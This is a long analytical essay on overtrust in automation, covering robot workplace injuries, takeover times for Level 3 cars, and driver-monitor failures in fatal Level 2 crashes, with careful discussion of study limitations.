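Since 2015, US employers under federal safety jurisdiction have had to report every work-related amputation, loss of an eye and hospital admission. In a 2024 analysis, Nathan Sanders and colleagues searched these severe injury reports and found 77 robot-related accidents between 2015 and 2022, about 10 a year.

| Type of robot | Accidents | Injuries | Most common injuries |
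|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 54 | 66 | Finger amputations; fractures of the head and torso |
| Mobile | 23 | 27 | Fractures of the legs and feet |

Deaths are rarer. Larry Layne, of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, found 41 robot-related deaths at work between 1992 and 2017. Stationary robots were involved in 83% of them. In most cases a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, often during maintenance.

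These numbers almost certainly understate the harm. Both analyses searched written descriptions for words such as "robot", so they would miss an accident that the employer attributed to a "machine". The severe injury reports also leave out private employers in states that run their own safety programs, including Michigan, the historic center of US carmaking.

The severe injury reports have no field for cobots, and their short descriptions often omit the robot's model, so they can't provide a reliable count of cobot injuries. A low count would also be hard to interpret, because power and force limiting should turn most serious impacts into bumps and bruises, which employers don't have to include in these reports. The eight hand collisions in the radio experiment would not have appeared in them either.

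The reports also don't include how many hours people spent near robots. Ten severe accidents a year could mean a tiny risk or a large one, depending on how often workers reached into a robot's path. Without that figure, nobody can use the reports to estimate *p*, the chance of failure in the cost-of-checking rule.

The records are even less informative about overtrust. Suppose an employer writes that a worker reached into a robot cell to clear a jam, and the robot started moving and crushed the worker's hand. The worker may have trusted a sensor to stop the robot, which would be overtrust if the sensor was unreliable or was never meant to do that. But the worker may have believed the power was off, or a colleague may have restarted the robot without looking. Or the worker may have known the danger and reached in because a supervisor was pressing them to restart the line. The employer's description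 fits all of these explanations, and only the first involves overtrust.

To tell these causes apart, an investigator would have to find out what the worker expected the robot to do, preferably before hindsight changed their account. It would also help to know how often other workers had reached in without being hurt. If they had all done so every day for years, checking may have come to seem unnecessary, as with the cat-feeding robot. If the worker had never reached in before, time pressure or confusion would be more likely.

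The records establish that robots seriously injure people and that maintenance is a particularly dangerous time. But we cannot tell from them what share of the injuries resulted from overtrust, so they are no evidence that the share is small.

### Workers' trust on the factory floor

Interviews and observation can capture what accident reports leave out. In 2015, Allison Sauppé and Bilge Mutlu published a study of three factories that used Baxter, a two-armed cobot with eyes displayed on a screen. Workers treated the robot partly as a social being. They relied on cues to understand what it was about to do, and these cues were important for feeling safe near it.

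This fits the laboratory finding that people respond to a robot's gaze during a handover. It also suggests how workers could come to trust a robot too much, because the eyes on its display can look attentive even when the robot has not detected the worker's hand. Sauppé and Mutlu did not test whether this happened, and a worker who feels safe next to a force-limited robot may well be right.

George Charalambous and colleagues later developed a questionnaire on trust in industrial robots, using trials with three machines. Trust depended on the robot's motion and speed, on whether people felt safe working with it, and on how reliable the robot and its gripper seemed. A factory could use such a questionnaire to find out whether trust rises over months of uneventful work. But to identify overtrust, the factory would also need records of the robot's drops, collisions and false starts, and of how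 often workers checked on the robot.

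## How long drivers need to answer a takeover request

When a Level 3 car on a motorway reaches the limit of its abilities, it has to return control while it is still moving, because it can't stop as easily as a cobot, which can usually stop and wait for a worker. Its designers must decide how early to issue the takeover request, which depends on how quickly drivers respond and how well they drive in the first few seconds afterwards.

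### From the alert to the first action

A driver who is reading on a tablet when the car beeps has to notice the beep, look up, work out what is wrong, and decide whether to brake or steer. The driver also has to put the tablet down and get their hands to the wheel and a foot to the pedals before acting. These steps overlap because people can start moving before they understand why they need to.

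Christian Gold and Klaus Bengler reported in 2014 that drivers looked at the road within about a second of a takeover request and touched the steering wheel after 1.5 to 1.8 seconds. Drivers can reach for the wheel as soon as they hear the alert because the movement is the same whatever has gone wrong. Understanding the situation takes longer because they have to look in several directions. To change lanes safely, they must find the obstacle, check the mirrors and judge how fast the cars behind are approaching.

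*Highly automated driving* (Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which the distracting task a driver had been doing made no difference to how soon their hands returned to the wheel, but significantly worsened the takeover.

Takeover time runs from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate action, which researchers often define as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. A short takeover time doesn't mean the takeover was safe, since a driver could respond within two seconds by swerving into another car. Researchers call how well the driver handles the situation takeover quality, and they have no agreed way to measure it. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, counted 38 indicators in the literature, including collisions, harsh steering and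 drivers' own ratings of comfort.

Schnebelen and colleagues' own experiment clearly showed the difference between takeover time and takeover quality. In a simulator, 113 drivers read a text for about six minutes while a Level 3 car followed another vehicle at 110 km/h. The vehicle ahead then changed lanes, revealing a stationary vehicle eight seconds away, and the car issued a takeover request. Two faster cars were approaching from behind in the left-hand lane, and the first was in the driver's blind spot within three seconds.

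Fifty of the 113 drivers crashed, most of them into the first fast car rather than the obstacle. Those who hit the car had responded soon enough to change lanes but had apparently missed or misjudged the car beside them. Of the 63 who avoided a crash, 41 stopped or slowed sharply and let both cars pass. The 44% crash rate does not estimate the rate on real roads, because the researchers chose a scenario that had split drivers roughly in half in an earlier study.

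### Five seconds or seven

Gold, Damböck and colleagues, in *Take over!* (2013), compared two warning times in a BMW simulator. Thirty-two BMW employees travelled at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway while doing a visual search task on a screen. The researchers told them that the automation was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it issued a request. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved to reveal a crash blocking the lane. The takeover request came at that moment, five seconds before the car would reach the crash for half the drivers and seven seconds before for the rest. Drivers had to look to find out that the middle lane was clear.

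Another group drove the same route by hand and received no alert. The last column of the table gives the hardest braking or swerving in each drive, averaged over the group.

| Group | Drivers analysed | First braking | First steering | Peak acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated, 5 seconds | 15 | 2.06 s | 2.27 s | 6.8 m/s² |
| Automated, 7 seconds | 13 | 3.10 s | 3.65 s | 5.7 m/s² |
| Manual, 5 seconds | 5 | – | – | 2.9 m/s² |
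| Manual, 7 seconds | 8 | – | – | 1.8 m/s² |

Drivers given seven seconds instead of five used at least half of the extra time before acting. By takeover time alone, they did worse than the five-second group, but some drivers in that group were clearly overwhelmed. Three of them stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

Gold and colleagues concluded that drivers react faster but generally worse when they have a shorter budget. The difference in acceleration, 6.8 versus 5.7, was not statistically significant, so it doesn't establish this. The comparison with manual driving is more informative. Drivers in the automated seven-second group had slightly more time left when they acted than manual drivers with a five-second budget, but their peak accelerations were about twice as high, so the extra time did not make up for having been disengaged from driving.

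Fewer than half of the drivers in each automated group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The researchers had left the middle lane empty, so there was no car in the blind spot to hit.

The manual results come from only 13 people. The experiment was also designed as a bad case. The researchers encouraged overtrust by describing the automation as flawless, and they excluded four drivers whose attention had been drawn to the crash. The figures therefore apply to people who are fully absorbed in something else, as Level 3 allows.

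### What 129 studies found

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies supplied 520 mean takeover times, each for one group of people under one set of conditions. These means averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

Much of this range comes from differences between the tasks. In one study near the short end, people had to brake when a red stop sign appeared, and took 0.87 seconds. At the long end, the car gave a 60-second countdown, and people took about 20 seconds. Their slower response isn't worrying, because they had no reason to hurry.

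To isolate the effect of single factors, Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same study and averaged the differences.

| Comparison | Change in mean takeover time | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s | 6 or more |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s | 6 or more |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert | +1.19 s | 4 or 5 |
| Other traffic instead of none | +0.49 s | 4 or 5 |
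| Visual task with hands free instead of no task | +0.29 s | 6 or more |
| Request the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s | 4 or 5 |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s | 6 or more |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s | 6 or more |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual-only alert | −1.41 s | 4 or 5 |

The largest effects are about half the average takeover time. Carmakers can easily act on one of these, the effect of the alert. For example, a driver watching a film may not see a light on the dashboard.

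Drivers take over faster when the situation is more urgent. Across all the studies, takeover times averaged 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in those with little urgency. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to motivation as well as ability, because drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seating position before they take over. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, cites a review in which drivers under no time pressure took 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer. A low average takeover time is therefore a poor design goal, since a carmaker could achieve it by giving drivers hardly any warning.

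Handheld devices cause a simpler delay, because the driver has to put them down. Gold and colleagues found no significant difference between a handheld tablet and a screen in the center console, but with 28 drivers they could easily have missed one. Zhang and colleagues recommend banning handheld tasks wherever urgent takeovers are possible.

In one cited experiment, moving the arms back to the driving position took longer than perceiving and processing the alert. That result concerns delay in the driver's first action, which a tablet can cause. It is compatible with the view that understanding is the main difficulty, because poor understanding can make that first action the wrong one.

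The effect of practice suggests that the overall average is too optimistic. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in more than one condition, so many of the recorded takeovers were not the driver's first. A driver who has not had a takeover request for three months is probably closer to a first-timer.

The averages also leave out the drivers who never responded, and those drivers matter most for safety. Age had no consistent effect, perhaps because older drivers compensate by being more cautious.

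### The slowest driver in a hundred

At 120 km/h, a car travels 90 metres in 2.7 seconds. A designer who allowed only that distance would give a large share of drivers too little time to take over. Liang and colleagues, who reviewed 100 articles, report that takeover times are typically right-skewed, with most drivers at the fast end and a minority taking much longer.

A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times form a bell curve, has this shape. Take a mean *m* of 2.7 seconds and assume a standard deviation *s* of 1.5 seconds. The mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of the logarithms follow from

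*σ² = ln(1 + s²/m²) = 0.27*

*μ = ln(m) − σ²/2 = 0.86*

One driver in a hundred would need more than e^(*μ* + 2.33*σ*), or about 7.9 seconds, to answer the request, and the car would travel 263 metres in that time. One driver in a thousand would need more than 11.7 seconds, in which the car would travel 390 metres.

These results depend heavily on the assumed standard deviation. If it is 1 second instead of 1.5, the slowest driver in a hundred needs 5.8 seconds, and if it is 2 seconds, that driver needs 10.1. The standard deviation of the 520 means in the meta-analysis, 1.45 seconds, measures variation between experimental conditions, not between individual drivers. The curve doesn't apply to a driver who has fallen asleep. Zhang and colleagues warn that their data cannot be used to determine how likely a crash is or what time budget would be safe.

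A takeover time shorter than the time budget does not guarantee a safe takeover, because the driver also needs time after the first action. Firm braking at 5 m/s² takes 111 metres to stop a car from 120 km/h. With a seven-second budget, the obstacle is 233 metres away when the request comes, so the driver has to start braking within 122 metres, or 3.7 seconds. Under the assumptions above, about one driver in five would start later than that. Far fewer would crash, because some would swerve or brake harder, and people act faster when they can see that danger is close.

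### Choosing a time budget

Researchers often give distracted drivers seven seconds to take over, though the time budgets they recommend range from 5 to 15 seconds. A review by Liang and colleagues compared recommended budgets with the takeover times in the same studies. On average, drivers took 2.65 seconds to act, and the recommended budget left them another 6 seconds, which the review calls the takeover buffer.

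How much time drivers should get also depends on speed. In one study that Liang and colleagues cite, seven seconds was suitable at 100 to 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h. They therefore want cars to predict each driver's takeover time, for instance from where the driver is looking and what is in their hands, and add a buffer.

This would work best when the takeover can be predicted well in advance, as it can before a motorway exit. It would help less when an obstacle appears suddenly. In both simulator experiments above, a vehicle ahead hid the obstacle until the last few seconds. If a car predicts that its driver will need nine seconds but detects the obstacle only five seconds away, it can gain time only by slowing down.

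A time budget might also be too long. Liang and colleagues propose an inverted U, in which takeovers improve as the budget grows and then get worse once it is longer than needed. They have not measured this curve, and its two sides are not equally well supported. The risks of a short budget include panicked reactions and collisions. With a long one, they expect safety to level off and the decline to come mainly from inefficiency and annoyance. The one danger they mention is that a driver who sees nothing wrong may mistake an early request for a false alarm and ignore it. However, older people in one study preferred 45 seconds to 15. Overall, the evidence favors giving too much time over too little.

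It is also unclear how well these numbers apply outside a simulator. Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported, which is less than half the average in the meta-analysis. But people who test cars for manufacturers are usually trained to watch the road, so an ordinary owner who is reading would probably take longer.

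In *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) concluded from track tests with real cars that drivers need at least 4.12 seconds to take over braking and 1.87 seconds to take over steering. These figures are weak evidence about Level 3. The tests used two experienced drivers who knew the procedure in advance, and Level 2 cars that never issued a takeover request, so the researchers measured the times from the cars' other warnings.

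### A long warning, then an automatic stop

No practical time budget will suit every driver, so Level 3 rules have to provide for a driver who doesn't respond. The main international rules are in UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021. It initially covered automated lane keeping at up to 60 km/h, and the limit rose to 130 km/h in 2023.

Under the regulation, the car keeps driving after it issues a takeover request and must make the warning more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", in which it switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². Except after a severe failure, it must wait at least 10 seconds after the request before starting the manoeuvre. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or steer to avoid it without waiting for the driver.

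In the lognormal example, only about 0.3% of drivers would still not have acted after 10 seconds, and the car would then stop itself. At 120 km/h, it would travel 333 metres during the warning and another 139 metres while stopping, so it might have to drive itself safely for 472 metres in a situation it had asked a person to handle.

Taking over is much easier at 60 km/h. The car travels 167 metres in the same 10 seconds, and firm braking can stop it in 28 metres. This is a good reason for Level 3 to have started in traffic jams.

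The automatic stop has two weaknesses. A car stopped in a motorway lane is a hazard, as the Honda in San Antonio was. The stop also doesn't help when drivers respond too soon. If a driver grabs the wheel after two seconds and steers into a car in the blind spot, the stop isn't triggered, because the driver responded before the deadline.

### Level 3 cars in late 2026

Two German carmakers sold Level 3 systems for their most expensive models and have since withdrawn them. BMW introduced its Personal Pilot L3 in March 2024 for an extra €6,000. According to heise's *Autonomous Driving*, it worked at up to 60 km/h on motorways with physically separated carriageways. BMW told drivers to be ready to resume control within a few seconds, for example at roadworks. BMW dropped the system from the 7 Series when it updated the car in spring 2026.

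Mercedes had already made the same decision about Drive Pilot, which it began selling in 2022. S&P Global (2026) notes that conditions and geography still limited the system even after its top speed in Germany rose to 95 km/h. Stellantis shelved its Level 3 program in 2025.

The companies gave commercial reasons for their retreat. *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (electrive, 2026) summarises their view that Level 3 is expensive and has few uses. Their retreat is therefore not evidence that drivers failed to answer takeover requests. But the commercial and takeover problems are probably connected. Restricting the system to low speeds and good weather makes a handover easier to manage, but it also gives customers few chances to use the system. *BMW's L3 Retreat* (TechInsights, 2026) described BMW's handover problem as "managed rather than solved".

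Mercedes now plans to skip Level 3. Its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, said in autumn 2026 that the company would concentrate on advanced Level 2 systems and expected Level 4 cars to enter mass production only after 2030, according to *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技. Some California owners are due to get early access to the new Level 2 system in December 2026. The reviewer Bierenkoven, in *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere*, found that it handled far more of San Francisco's streets than expected. But because it is a Level 2 system, drivers have no guaranteed amount of time to take over.

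China, by contrast, granted its first conditional approvals for Level 3 cars in December 2025 and introduced mandatory safety standards for Levels 3 and 4 in August 2026 (Global Times, *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows*, 2026). Volkswagen has begun road tests in Hefei and wants its technology ready by 2027 (People's Daily Online, *Volkswagen begins Level 3 autonomous driving road tests in east China*, 2026).

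TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026) reports that BYD received a permit in December 2026 to test Level 3 cars at up to 120 km/h. That is twice the top speed of BMW's system. A driver who takes 7.9 seconds to respond would travel twice as far in that time, and the car would then need four times the distance to stop. Tests at this speed could provide the missing real-car evidence if they eventually include ordinary drivers who are looking away from the road.

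### Removing the driver from the plan

A carmaker can also stop relying on the person in the car. Google's self-driving car project, now Waymo, chose to do this after lending its cars to employees for motorway commutes in about 2012 and 2013. According to Google's 2015 account, the employees had signed a promise to supervise the car at all times and knew that a camera was filming them, but one still turned round to look for a laptop in the back seat while the car was travelling at 65 mph.

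In 2017 John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, showed reporters footage of test users putting on makeup, using their phones and, in one case, napping. He said people found it hard to take over because they had lost awareness of the context. The company stopped developing systems that needed a person to step in and worked only on cars that could reach a safe state by themselves.

Google never published how many employees behaved this way or how often. They were supposed to watch the road continuously, as at Level 2, so their behavior reveals more about supervision than about how quickly an attentive person can answer a takeover request. Another company could have responded to the same footage by adding a camera that warns drivers when they look away.

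Google's choice avoids the problem of takeover time because nobody in the car has to respond. However, Waymo did not offer driverless rides to the general public until 2020, and then only in part of the Phoenix area. Its cars can still send remote staff a request for advice about a confusing scene, but the car still does the driving, and its safety is not supposed to depend on an answer within seconds.

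## Why watching the road does not guarantee a response

A Level 2 car can fail silently, so carmakers have fitted cameras and steering-wheel sensors to keep drivers looking at the road. But some drivers run into an obstacle while looking straight at it.

### Twenty-one crashes on a test track

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. The crashes occurred within a group of 76 of these drivers. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues later analysed the videos of that group in more detail in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021).

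Each participant sat at the wheel of a Volvo that followed another car around a rural track at up to 70 km/h. A safety driver in the back seat simulated a highly reliable automated system. The researchers had told participants beforehand that the system had limits, that participants had to supervise it throughout, and that they might have to step in for hazards such as an object in the lane. Sixty of the 76 participants received this information in classroom training, and the other 16 received it in written instructions.

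During the drive, a test leader watched the participant's eyes on video and triggered a reminder after long or repeated glances away from the road. Thirty participants also had to keep their hands on the wheel and received a reminder if they let go for more than five seconds.

After 30 minutes the car came over a crest, and a stationary object appeared in the lane about 11 seconds ahead. The object was a garbage bag for 46 participants and an inflatable car for 30. The vehicle in front then blocked the view until it swerved out of the lane, when the object was about three seconds away. The automation did not brake or give a warning.

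Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object. The reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road and, where required, their hands on the wheel. All but one of the 76 looked ahead throughout the last two seconds. Some of those who crashed never touched the wheel.

Victor and colleagues call the problem an expectation mismatch. The driver sees the hazard but expects the car to deal with it, and so does not realize they need to act. Afterwards, 95% of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to do something, although the researchers had told them otherwise.

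### Noticing early and steering late

After the event, participants rated how much they had trusted the automation to handle it. Pipkorn and colleagues compared the 46 who reported high trust with the 26 who reported low trust. The other four, none of whom crashed, reported trust in between. The times are medians, counted back from the moment the car reached the object.

| | High trust | Low trust |
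|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 46 | 26 |
| Crashed | 21 | 0 |
| First sign of surprise | 7.6 s before | 7.3 s before |
| Hands to the wheel, if not already there | 1.2 s before | 2.4 s before |
| Started to steer | 1.1 s before | 1.9 s before |

Both groups noticed something odd at about the same time, but the high-trust drivers then waited longer to do anything about it. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest an explanation based on looming, the growth of an object in a driver's view as it gets closer. An object of width *W* at distance *D* takes up an angle of roughly *W/D*. If the car approaches at speed *v*, that angle grows at a rate of

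*W × v / D²*

so halving the distance makes the object grow four times as fast. A driver who expects to do the braking reacts when the growth is still slow. One who expects the car to brake tolerates more of it, because an object also looms for a while when the car is about to brake in time.

Based on the medians, the car was about 21 metres from the object when the typical high-trust driver steered, compared with 37 metres for the typical low-trust driver. At constant speed, distance is proportional to the time left, and the rate at which an object appears to grow is inversely proportional to the square of its distance. The object therefore appeared to be growing roughly three times as fast when the high-trust driver steered ((1.91/1.10)² ≈ 3).

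Pipkorn and colleagues acknowledge a serious weakness in the trust ratings. A driver who has just hit an object may report having trusted the car because that explains the crash, and one who steered around it may conclude that they never trusted the car much. The ratings therefore show that trust and crashing are associated, but not that trust caused the crashes. High trust was also not enough to cause a crash, since 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided the object.

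### Other reasons the drivers might have crashed

Drivers hit the inflatable car about as often as the garbage bag: 8 of the 30 who faced the car hit it (27%), compared with 13 of the 46 who faced the bag (28%). Some drivers may have thought the bag was harmless, and driving over a bag can be safer than swerving, but this can't be the main reason for the collisions.

Like the volunteers in the robot evacuation experiment, the drivers may have assumed that the researchers would keep them safe. If so, they were still wrongly expecting someone else to act, but their crash rate would be a poor guide to ordinary driving.

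Inattention earlier in the drive is harder to rule out. A separate analysis of the same drivers found that 70% of those who crashed had looked at the road relatively little during the preceding half hour. Among high-trust drivers, those who crashed also seemed to show surprise later than those who didn't, but the difference was not significant after Pipkorn and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. Some drivers may therefore have looked at the object without having followed the situation closely enough to understand it. Both explanations can be true of the same driver, because someone who expects the car to cope has less reason to watch the road.

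Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no clear difference. Nine of the 30 drivers with this rule crashed, as did 12 of the 46 without it. In *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020) describe a simulator study at Delft University of Technology that suggests a hand on the wheel does help. Students supervised an automated car while doing a memory task on a laptop. After a minute, the car drove at a fallen tree without warning. Ten of 13 students with their hands off the wheel made no response, compared with 2 of 13 who had to keep a hand on it. Both groups spent about three-quarters of the drive looking away from the road, so keeping a hand on the wheel did not help by making students watch the road more.

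Cabrall and colleagues suggest that touching the wheel reminds people that steering is their job. The students may also have been unsure what they were allowed to do, which would matter more for those told to keep their hands off. When a second obstacle appeared a minute later, two people in each group failed to respond. All the drives lasted less than three minutes, so the study provides little evidence about supervision over a long journey. I would give the track experiment more weight on that question.

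The 76 Volvo drivers all used automation, but the Delft study included a comparison group of twelve other students who drove by hand while doing the same laptop task. None of them hit either obstacle.

### Can training change what drivers expect?

If expectations cause the late response, changing them should change how fast people respond. Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, tested this with 96 drivers for the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Some drivers received training that described the car's automated steering as very capable, and others were told it was limited. The car's steering ability also varied, so the training was wrong for some drivers.

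The participants drove on public roads and then on a test track, where the car either drifted out of its lane or came upon a slow vehicle that had been hidden from view. Training had no measurable effect on how quickly they responded. It did affect their earlier driving on public roads, where people with high expectations were more likely to take their hands off the wheel.

This counts against a simple version of the expectation account, in which drivers' beliefs about what the car can do determine when they act. A more plausible version is that experience of a car that works soon outweighs what an instructor said about it, which would also explain why clear instructions failed to protect the Volvo drivers. But none of these studies has shown that changing drivers' expectations reduces crashes.

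Several drivers in the study by Russell and colleagues relied on the car's cruise control to brake for the slow vehicle. After the surprise, participants watched the road more and kept their hands on the wheel more. Their reported trust, which was already high, did not change significantly, so a questionnaire alone would have missed the change in behavior.

Drivers may also respond slowly without having false expectations of the automation. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), 48 people drove through a simulated town, sometimes by hand and sometimes with automation that they knew could not detect any hazards. When driving by hand, most acted before a potential hazard became real, for example before a pedestrian walking towards the road stepped into it. With the automation on, they tended to wait until the danger was real. However,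 Lee and colleagues had asked them to keep the automation engaged as much as possible, which gave them a good reason to wait and see whether the pedestrian stopped.

### What a prompt adds

*The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) reports the track experiment alongside a second one in which drivers did not have to supervise the automation. Shortly before the hazard came into view, the car asked them to take over. All of them resumed control, none collided, and they handled the hazard about as well as they did after driving manually.

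The experiments differed in more than the prompt. The second used automated drives of less than 15 minutes, and its drivers had their hands on the controls before they saw anything dangerous. Still, the drop from 21 crashes to none suggests that people can respond well when they know it is their turn to act.

A car that fails silently cannot give such a prompt, and the garbage bag represented a hazard that the car's sensors would miss.

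### Two fatal crashes with BlueCruise

The San Antonio crash of February 2024 was one of two that the NTSB investigated together. The Ford's camera tracked the driver's eyes, and the car sounded an alert when he had looked away from the road for about five seconds. The last two alerts came 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. At the second alert, the stopped Honda was about 270 metres ahead and in plain view.

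The driver only had to look towards the road to clear an alert, and any forward glance of at least 0.2 seconds normally reset the five-second timer. In the last five seconds he looked at the central screen, which would have shown directions to a charging station, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, alternating with forward glances of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The monitoring system classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. With this timer, a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds out of every five and never hear an alert.

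The second crash happened in Philadelphia at 3:16 a.m. on March 3, 2024. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane of Interstate 95, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A Ford of the same model, also in hands-free mode, hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph and killed both men. As in San Antonio, neither the Ford nor its driver braked or swerved. The Ford's sensors registered a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact, with the lowest possible confidence, so emergency braking did not activate.

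According to the monitoring system, this driver looked ahead for all of the last five seconds. But a photograph its camera took two seconds before impact shows her holding what looks like a phone near the top of the steering wheel. When investigators put another driver in the same position and had him look at a phone, the system recorded him as looking through the windshield.

Other causes contributed to both crashes. The NTSB estimated the Philadelphia driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice the legal limit of 0.08, and cannabis may have impaired her further. She was also driving about 27 mph over the 45 mph limit in a work zone, which gave her about 5 seconds to see the Elantra instead of up to 7.9. Another car had just swerved around the Elantra, which may have left her even less time to see it. In San Antonio, police saw no signs that the Ford driver was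 drunk, but the Honda driver's blood alcohol was about 0.33, which may be why his car had stopped in the middle of a motorway.

The NTSB concluded that both Ford drivers relied too much on the automation. That inference is reasonable, but investigators never interviewed either driver, and drivers also stare at maps and phones when they aren't using automation. The San Antonio driver knew the car well, having bought it new and driven it almost 12,000 miles. Much less is known about the Philadelphia driver's experience, and alcohol alone could explain why she did not react.

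Neither crash closely matches the Volvo experiment, because one driver barely looked at the road and the other was probably looking at her phone. The crashes are better evidence that a monitoring system can record an inattentive driver as attentive.

### When supervising is the job

Unlike ordinary drivers, paid professionals have agreed to work as safety monitors, but they can also fail to pay attention. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was paying the woman behind the wheel to supervise the car. Investigators found that her phone had been streaming a television show and that she looked up about a second before the impact.

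The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software kept changing its classification of her and did not predict her path correctly. Uber had also stopped using a second operator in the car, and managers rarely checked the footage from the camera that filmed the remaining one. The crash shows that pay and a clear duty do not guarantee attention. We can't tell from one crash whether professionals are generally better than ordinary drivers, and because Uber rarely checked on its operators, this one is a poor test of what professional supervision could achieve.

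### Satisfying the monitor

Because a driver monitor cannot measure whether someone is ready to act, it measures a proxy, such as the force on the steering wheel or the direction of the eyes. Drivers can learn to satisfy the proxy without supervising the car. In the fatal Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016, Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes and had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time.

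The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, studied how drivers adapt to reminders. Alexandra Mueller and colleagues gave 14 people a Tesla for about a month each. With Autopilot on, the drivers got an initial hands-on-wheel warning every 3.2 miles on average. In about half the cases, they already had a hand on the wheel but weren't turning it enough for the sensor to detect it. Over the weeks, they let far fewer warnings escalate to the next stage.

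That last result shows that the drivers had clearly learned what the car required. They could stop a warning with a small tug on the wheel, and the researchers found that they often looked away or did other things around the time of the warnings. A count of warnings doesn't measure whether they had also become better at spotting hazards, even though a carmaker could present it as proof that reminders teach people to respond.

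Stricter rules can close some gaps. Euro NCAP, which rates car safety in Europe, looks for systems that detect when a driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds out of 30. Only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The NTSB estimated that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash, so such a system should have identified him as distracted. Euro NCAP also tests whether the car can detect a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. The NTSB has asked Ford to make similar changes in its new cars.

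Another warning might not have saved the Honda's driver, since two had already failed to make the Ford's driver look properly. Even a perfect eye tracker would have recorded most of the people who hit the garbage bag as watching the road. Drivers' responses to reminders are a more promising sign. The Volvo team found that drivers who were slow to look back at the road after a reminder were more likely to crash later. A car could therefore use its reminders to test whether the driver is still involved, though drivers might learn to pass these tests without staying involved.

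Cabrall and colleagues reversed the roles, so that the person drove and the automation took over only when an eye tracker found the driver distracted. These drivers looked away less than drivers supervising automation, but hit 45 of the 102 obstacles they met. The researchers attribute 37 of these collisions to software faults or to drivers who tried to avoid the obstacle but couldn't get control back. The idea may be sound, but this version created a new handover problem.

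### The Autopilot recall

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because Autopilot did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. A software update made the warnings more prominent and suspended the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly ignored them.

NHTSA closed the investigation behind the recall in April 2024. It had reviewed 956 crashes and found 211 in which the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. The agency described a gap between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, which is close to what Victor and colleagues call expectation mismatch. However, the crash files can't show how many drivers saw the obstacle and waited for the car to act, and how many never looked.

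NHTSA closed that investigation and immediately opened another to find out whether the update had worked. Some updated cars had crashed, and part of the remedy was opt-in and easy to reverse. In January 2026, Tesla stopped offering Autopilot on new cars in the US and Canada and instead promoted its more capable Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which is also a Level 2 system, so the driver's duty has not changed.

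The regulator has still not set a performance standard for driver monitors. The NTSB first asked it to help develop one in 2020, and in March 2026 asked it to require monitors that detect phones in the line of sight and short glances away from the road that add up. Since July 2026, the European Union has required all new cars to include a system that warns distracted drivers.

### Do Level 2 systems prevent crashes?

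An automated system that sometimes makes its driver less attentive could still save lives overall if it prevents more crashes than it causes. Tesla's own figures seem to show a large benefit. For the third quarter of 2025, the company reported one crash for every 6.4 million miles its cars were driven with Autopilot, and one for about every million miles without it.

People mostly use such systems on motorways, where crashes are rarer. Suppose that, with or without automation, there is one crash per million miles on motorways and four per million on other roads. If a quarter of manual driving is on motorways, manual drivers have 3.25 crashes per million miles. If 90% of automated driving is on motorways, automated cars have 1.3. Automation appears to prevent 60% of crashes, although in this example it prevents none.

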